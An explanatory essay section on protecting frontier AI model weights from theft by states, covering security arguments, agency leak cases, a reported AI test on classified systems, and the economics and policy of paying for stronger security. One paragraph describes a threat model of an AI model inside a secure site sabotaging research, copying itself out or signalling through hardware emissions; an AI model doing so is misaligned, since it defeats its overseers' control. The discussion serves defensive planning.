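Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think that AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes the view seriously and states it well.

In his account of the opposing view, security mainly slows a lab down. Restricting access to the weights reduces the number of people who can contribute, and dividing up knowledge reduces the number who see each research problem. Brundage, writing in early 2025, thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. A measure that halved a lab's pace, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor, would be untenable. Most measures would do much less harm than that, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. Some could destroy the open, fast-moving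 research that gives the lab its lead, leaving less worth stealing.

Brundage replies that he would concentrate on protecting the weights and let most research ideas go, since ideas leak so easily. Almost no use of a model, even by the lab's own researchers, requires direct access to the weights. A lab could therefore put them behind a narrow interface that allows only approved kinds of questions and answers, in limited amounts, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. It could set the balance between security and convenience separately for each model. Brundage wrote that he had yet to see an argument that this approach was impossible.

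The argument is persuasive about where to concentrate security. It is weaker on the exceptions to "almost all uses", which include training and some interpretability research, because a frontier lab can't give these up. The draft standard is meant to preserve both by moving them into the enclaves, where work is slower and more restricted.

Brundage also sets a more modest goal than perfect security: making it much more expensive to steal a model than to build one. He cites reports that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, cost about a billion dollars, and he expects training a model to cost more than that soon. But higher training costs also make the defender's job harder. RAND's OC5 budget stops at $1 billion, and a state might reasonably spend more than that to steal a model that would cost it $5 billion to train. A state that can't buy enough advanced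 chips might pay even more, since it couldn't build the model in time at any price.

Brundage's position is closer to his opponents' than it seems. He agrees that full protection would be too great a burden for one company, and relies on governments and rivals to share the work. The "doomers" he describes mostly argue that protection is too burdensome. Neither side has shown that the engineering is impossible, and they disagree about how much speed a lab would lose.

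### How well governments keep their own secrets

Governments already have the isolated networks, vetted staff and guarded buildings that a lab would need. Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case, since no one has ever stolen one and set it off in a city. But Brundage points out that states have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years securing them. That record took decades of national effort, so it doesn't show that a company could do the same by 2028.

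The storage of signing keys is a closer technical comparison. Certificate authorities keep their root keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. RAND's proposed sealed device would apply the same idea to model weights. But a typical root key is about 512 bytes, while a two-terabyte model is four billion times larger and runs on many chips at once. The model's size makes it much harder to seal inside a device, though also harder to steal unnoticed.

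Intelligence agencies have also failed to protect their secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a huge number of secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). From 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and other attackers built one of them into the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. In the Vault 7 case, a CIA task force estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, and the agency didn't realise until the material appeared online. So an insider may already have taken as much data from a classified network as a frontier model takes up.

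Vault 7 is the strongest case against relying on file size alone. But the task force found that people shared administrator passwords and that the CIA had no effective controls on removable drives. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its administrators only after Snowden left. Both agencies lacked measures included in SL3 or the draft SL5 standard, so the thefts are better evidence that skilled, well-funded organisations neglect such measures than that the measures fail.

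If the NSA and the CIA couldn't keep up their discipline, a young company that is hiring quickly might do no better. That is a reason to doubt whether a lab will maintain SL5 for years, but it doesn't show that nobody can build it.

Other famous cases are less relevant. Stuxnet reached machines with no internet connection, but it was sabotage rather than theft. In July 2026, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Breach of DHS Information-Sharing Network* (2026) described the compromise of a Homeland Security network that federal, state, local and tribal police and private companies had shared for more than two decades. This case is less relevant because a network with that many users is more like the service a lab offers its customers than like an enclave.

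### Did an AI model break into America's classified systems?

If AI can now break into classified networks within hours, those networks are poor evidence of the security a lab could achieve. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, seemed to say in June 2026 that it can. Citing General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, he said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks.

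The official record confirms only that the hearing took place. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) page lists the date, 11 June, and four witnesses, from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute. Nobody from the NSA testified, so Warner was repeating a remark that Rudd had made elsewhere. The NSA has published no results.

*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an unnamed official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive systems. The model found some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. In *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* (Straight Arrow), Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's statement in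 *The Economist*, says it would be a mistake to read it literally and that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that an AI model quickly found flaws in sensitive government systems during an authorised test. This still matters because it suggests that such systems contain flaws that people had missed. But nobody has said publicly how many systems the testers examined, how much help the model had, or whether the test began inside the networks. The starting point matters because an attacker outside an isolated network must first find a way in.

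### Whether AI favours the attacker

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw, and whichever side acts on it first gains the advantage.

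Attackers usually act faster than defenders. Nevo argues that attackers can use a new tool at once, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate the changes. Repairs can also do damage, even at a top intelligence agency. In November 2026 the NSA's classified communications network had an outage, which the Director of National Intelligence linked to work on updating PHP, a common program for running websites (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

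Defenders can also lose their tools for political reasons. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and had to switch both models off for everyone within hours. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders protested, saying the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, attackers could use other models for this work while many defenders waited to regain access.

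But defenders can search their own systems for flaws first, and they can reduce the amount of code they need to search. An enclave that runs a small amount of signed code has far less code that could contain a flaw than a lab's ordinary network, which has billions of lines. AI could also help with the mathematical proofs in RAND's design, which have long been too laborious for most software.

For now, the 2026 evidence suggests that AI gives attackers an advantage against large, changing systems, which is what most labs have. The advantage should be much smaller against a site built to SL5, because many of its defences don't depend on complicated software. For example, a device that passes only 10 kilobits a second limits even the most skilled attacker to that rate, though AI might help to compress the weights.

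An SL5 site would also have a capable AI inside it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider. They say it might be able to send signals by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware. Many of the defences against spies would also work against such a model, but the first draft has no measures designed specifically for it.

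## What stronger security would cost and who would pay

Engineers know roughly how to build much of what SL5 requires, at least for a site that doesn't serve the public. So when a lab says it cannot protect its weights, it may mean that protection is too expensive, or that it cannot afford to pay for protection while its rivals don't. Testing either claim requires cost figures as well as engineering knowledge.

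"Too expensive" can refer to four burdens. A lab spends money on buildings, special hardware and outside tests. It needs security staff, who are scarce. Its researchers get less done because they wait for approvals and lose some of their tools. Their slower work gives competitors an advantage. Only this last burden depends on what rivals do, so a rule that slowed every lab equally would remove most of it.

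### The few public figures

No frontier lab publishes its security budget, and there is no detailed public estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost. In early 2024, a former member of a lab's security team guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. RAND said only that sufficient security would need much more investment than the labs were on track to make.

Slightly more is known about staff. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time employees in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, and in 2025 the company expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security. If a lab had 5,000 employees and a tenth of them worked on security, at a cost of $1 million each per year, it would spend $500 million a year on security staff. If the same lab spent $30 billion a year in total, SL5 would cost $10 billion under the one-third guess, twenty times as much.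 With estimates this far apart, nobody outside the labs can say whether SL5 is affordable.

According to Constantin, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Its security budget would be better evidence of how seriously it takes security, given Anne Neuberger's complaint about the labs' spending.

Spending on data centres is much better documented. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. Some analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The $500 million in the example is less than 0.1 per cent of the 2026 total. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't control these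 companies' budgets, and data centres earn revenue while security mostly prevents losses. The comparison shows that the industry as a whole could afford the spending, but not that every lab could.

### The price of delay

For a fast-growing company, lost time may cost more than equipment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that getting a site running quickly matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value.

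The estimate gives a rough price for delays that security work might cause, though it is not about security. If the cost is proportional to the site's size and the length of the delay, a three-month delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.25 billion. A lab could then justify spending up to that amount on extra builders and engineers to avoid the delay.

IAPS points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the beginning, and that some cannot be added later. US data centre companies increased their spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024. If they build their next sites without protection against state attackers, adding it later will cost more. If a lab then says it cannot afford that protection, earlier decisions by the lab and its suppliers may be the reason.

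The SL5 Task Force wants labs to prepare early so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Labs would pay for buildings and hardware in advance but put off most of the disruption to their research until they had a model that needed SL5. A good argument against working under SL5 rules today is therefore not necessarily a good argument against preparing for them.

Nobody has published measurements of how much any security level slows AI research. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs, that government clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She wants labs to reach SL5, so she has little reason to exaggerate these problems. A lab could measure the slowdown by moving a few teams into a secure environment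 for three months and comparing their progress with that of similar teams outside.

### What a company would spend for its own sake

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out a standard economic model of how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. An attack succeeds with probability *v* if the company buys no extra security, and with a lower probability, *S(z, v)*, if it spends *z*. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.

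> Net benefit = [*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

The company's expected loss without extra security is *vL*. It should keep spending until the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar helps, that each helps less than the one before, and that no amount buys perfect security.

They then study two families of functions for *S*. In one, each extra million dollars removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. That can be written as *S* = *v*e<sup>−*az*</sup>, where *a* measures how well the spending works. If *x* stands for *a* times the expected loss, the best spending is this share of the expected loss:

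> Best spending ÷ expected loss = ln(*x*) ÷ *x*

This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, when *x* is about 2.7. It is lower when security works less well than that, because less of it is worth buying, and when security works better, because a smaller budget is enough. In the other family, the share also stays below 37 per cent, and in that family's simplest version it never exceeds 25 per cent.

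In the first family, a company may also do best to spend nothing on protecting information that is very easy to steal. If the potential loss is $400,000 and security is as effective as Gordon and Loeb assume in their example, extra security is worth buying only when an attack would otherwise succeed between about 10 and 70 per cent of the time. Above that range, each dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. A lab that expects a top state operation to succeed whatever it does could therefore maximise its profits by spending nothing on defences against such operations.

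### Harm to everyone else

Suppose a lab would lose $10 billion if someone stole its weights, and the chance of a theft is 20 per cent without more security. Its expected loss is $2 billion, so it should spend at most about $740 million on more security. If the thief would also do $40 billion of harm to other people, for example through cyberattacks, the total expected loss is $10 billion, and the most that would be worth spending rises to about $3.7 billion. The lab's own limit stays at about $740 million because other people would bear the additional harm.

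These figures are upper limits on spending, and the best amount depends on how much that spending reduces risk. The table assumes that each $740 million spent removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk, which makes the best amount for the lab exactly equal to its upper limit.

| | Best for the lab alone | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $740 million | $1.9 billion |
| Remaining chance of theft | 7.4% | 1.5% |
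| Lab's expected loss | $740 million | $150 million |
| Other people's expected loss | $2.9 billion | $590 million |
| Total cost | $4.4 billion | $2.7 billion |

Spending the extra $1.2 billion would reduce expected losses by $2.9 billion, but only about $590 million of that benefit would go to the lab, leaving it about $600 million worse off. Its managers could honestly tell shareholders that $740 million was the right budget, even though it would be far too little for everyone else.

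The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that companies may be led to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity because some of the harm from attacks falls on others. A lab can therefore underinvest without being careless or dishonest, and it doesn't answer its critics by saying that its security budget matches its own business risk.

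Companies also spend too little because customers can't see how good their security is. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models this problem and finds that either setting a legal minimum for security or making companies bear their clients' losses would correct it. Stolen weights are a harder case because many victims would not be the lab's customers, so they could not switch to a safer company.

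### When the 37 per cent limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applies to every function that meets their assumptions. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, but he changed several of the assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson then showed that the best spending can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss even under the original assumptions. If the function is allowed to be slightly less smooth, the share can approach 100 per cent.

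In Willemson's basic examples, a fixed sum removes the threat completely. In the extreme case, each dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left, so a company has little reason to stop halfway. The lab in the example might then spend almost $2 billion to prevent its own losses, while the limit would be almost $10 billion if everyone's losses were counted. The percentage changes, but the second limit is still five times the first.

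Two other features of AI security make 37 per cent a poor guide. Gordon and Loeb assume that extra security has no new fixed costs, but SL5 needs special buildings and chips before it provides much protection. Fixed costs can raise optimal spending above 37 per cent of the expected loss, or reduce it to zero if they are high enough. Attackers also respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also acts strategically, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than in Gordon and Loeb's model.

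Gordon and Loeb also say they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. An AI model that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a national asset, and its theft may be catastrophic. The calculation can therefore help explain why a lab's interests differ from the public's, but it can't be used to set the lab's security budget.

### Who could share the bill

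A government could close the gap in the example by requiring the additional security or by making the lab liable for the $40 billion of harm to others. Under a requirement, the lab would bear the $600 million net cost, and its domestic rivals would face the same rule. Liability would work only if courts could trace the harm to the theft and the lab could pay. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $15 billion has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

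A subsidy would leave the lab no worse off. If the government paid 80 per cent of all security spending above $740 million, the lab would choose to spend the full $1.9 billion. Taxpayers would contribute about $950 million, and other people's expected losses would fall by about $2.4 billion. But officials would need to know what the lab would have spent anyway, and the lab would have a reason to understate it.

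Thiergart suggests rewarding labs that reach a certain security level in ways that need less public money, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. By the Carnegie Endowment's estimate, an exemption that opened a one-gigawatt site three months earlier could be worth about $1.25 billion, twice the lab's net cost in the example. But some of the burden might fall on the people the building rules protect.

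RAND has outlined four ways to organise such arrangements. They differ in who pays and whether a careless rival could stay out.

| Arrangement | Who would mainly pay | Could a careless rival stay out? |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards for high-risk developers | The labs | Not if the law covers it |
| Government approval for federal use | Labs that want federal business | Yes, by giving up that business |
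| Certification by an industry consortium | The member labs | Yes, unless customers insist on a certificate |
| Self-regulation with government intelligence and expertise | The labs and taxpayers | Yes |

Only enforced standards directly solve the problem of a rival that refuses to pay for stronger security, and even they would not bind developers in other countries. They would also need inspections, because labs can't see one another's security and each may suspect the others of cheating.

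Companies have less reason to pay for some defences because their rivals would benefit too. If two labs use the same supplier's software, a lab that pays to repair it also protects its competitor, so each has a reason to wait for the other to pay. ARI (2026) argues that no single company can defend against weaknesses that span several companies. It wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, help companies share information about threats, and fund more security research.

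How much outside help a lab needs depends on the security level it is aiming for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes reaching SL5 while staying productive and competitive as demanding "unprecedented coordination". Thiergart, who helps lead the task force, says that SL5 requires industry and government to work together, unlike SL4 and the levels below it. The argument that a lab cannot secure its models alone is therefore much stronger for SL5 than for SL4, and weak for SL3.

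### Does the lab want the help it says it needs?

A lab that wants to improve its security but fears losing to competitors should welcome a rule that binds every lab. If it opposes every such rule, competition is probably not its real objection. Opposing one bill is much weaker evidence, because the bill may be badly written or require expensive measures that do little to protect model weights.

Support for regulation can also be self-serving. If compliance cost every lab $500 million a year, a lab with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while a lab with $50 billion would spend 1 per cent. The larger lab might support the rule because it would hurt a smaller rival. A lab can also safely praise a bill that it doesn't expect to become law.

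A lab's support is more convincing if the lab gives something up for it now. For example, a lab could let inspectors in before the law requires it, publish its estimate of the cost of SL4, or order secure hardware before its rivals do. It could also say in advance exactly what it would do if the others agreed. Anthropic has partly done this by promising to meet its industry-wide recommendations if all relevant competitors have strong protections. If they ever do, outsiders will be able to check whether Anthropic keeps its promise.

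If a lab asked for government help and the government refused, that would support the lab's claim to need that help. But if the lab turned down a reasonable offer because it came with inspections, the obstacle would be the lab's own preferences.

### Safety research and the race between labs

People who worry about AI risk have their own reasons to hesitate over heavy security. Much safety research involves testing the newest models, examining how they work internally and looking for ways around the systems that monitor them. This requires broad access to the models that a secure lab would restrict most. Researchers might wait days for approval, lose the right to export detailed results, and have fewer colleagues to discuss their findings with. Security could therefore slow safety research more than work on making models more capable. Less careful labs might also take the lead if only the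 careful ones accepted these limits.

The reply is that theft also gives away a lab's lead, and gives it to someone willing to steal. The thief can remove the model's safeguards and need not continue the lab's safety work. A lab that knows a rival could copy its best model also has less freedom to pause for safety tests, because the rival could use the copy during the pause. Poor security can also damage safety research directly. An intruder who corrupts the data used to train a monitoring system might disable the system without stealing anything.

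Suppose a lab is six months ahead and strict security slows it by 20 per cent for a year. It would lose 2.4 months of its lead to rivals that don't slow down. It might lose the whole six months if a rival with enough chips stole its model. If security prevented theft completely, it would preserve more of the lead on average only if the chance of theft without it was above 40 per cent. With a twelve-month lead, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

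A lab with a short lead can therefore argue that it would lose more of that lead by adopting heavy security than by risking theft. But this argument leaves out any harm the thief might do. It also assumes that rivals won't slow down, though a shared security rule could slow the rivals it covers. Theft also matters more if the model can do AI research, because it could help the thief build its successor, whereas a stolen chatbot soon becomes outdated.

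A lab can limit how much security slows safety research by applying the strictest rules only to its most dangerous models. Researchers could do early work on weaker models and have priority when they need the secure environment. Some tests would still require the strongest model, because a method that controls a weaker model may fail on a stronger one. A lab that says security would hurt safety research should be able to name those tests and say how much longer they would take.
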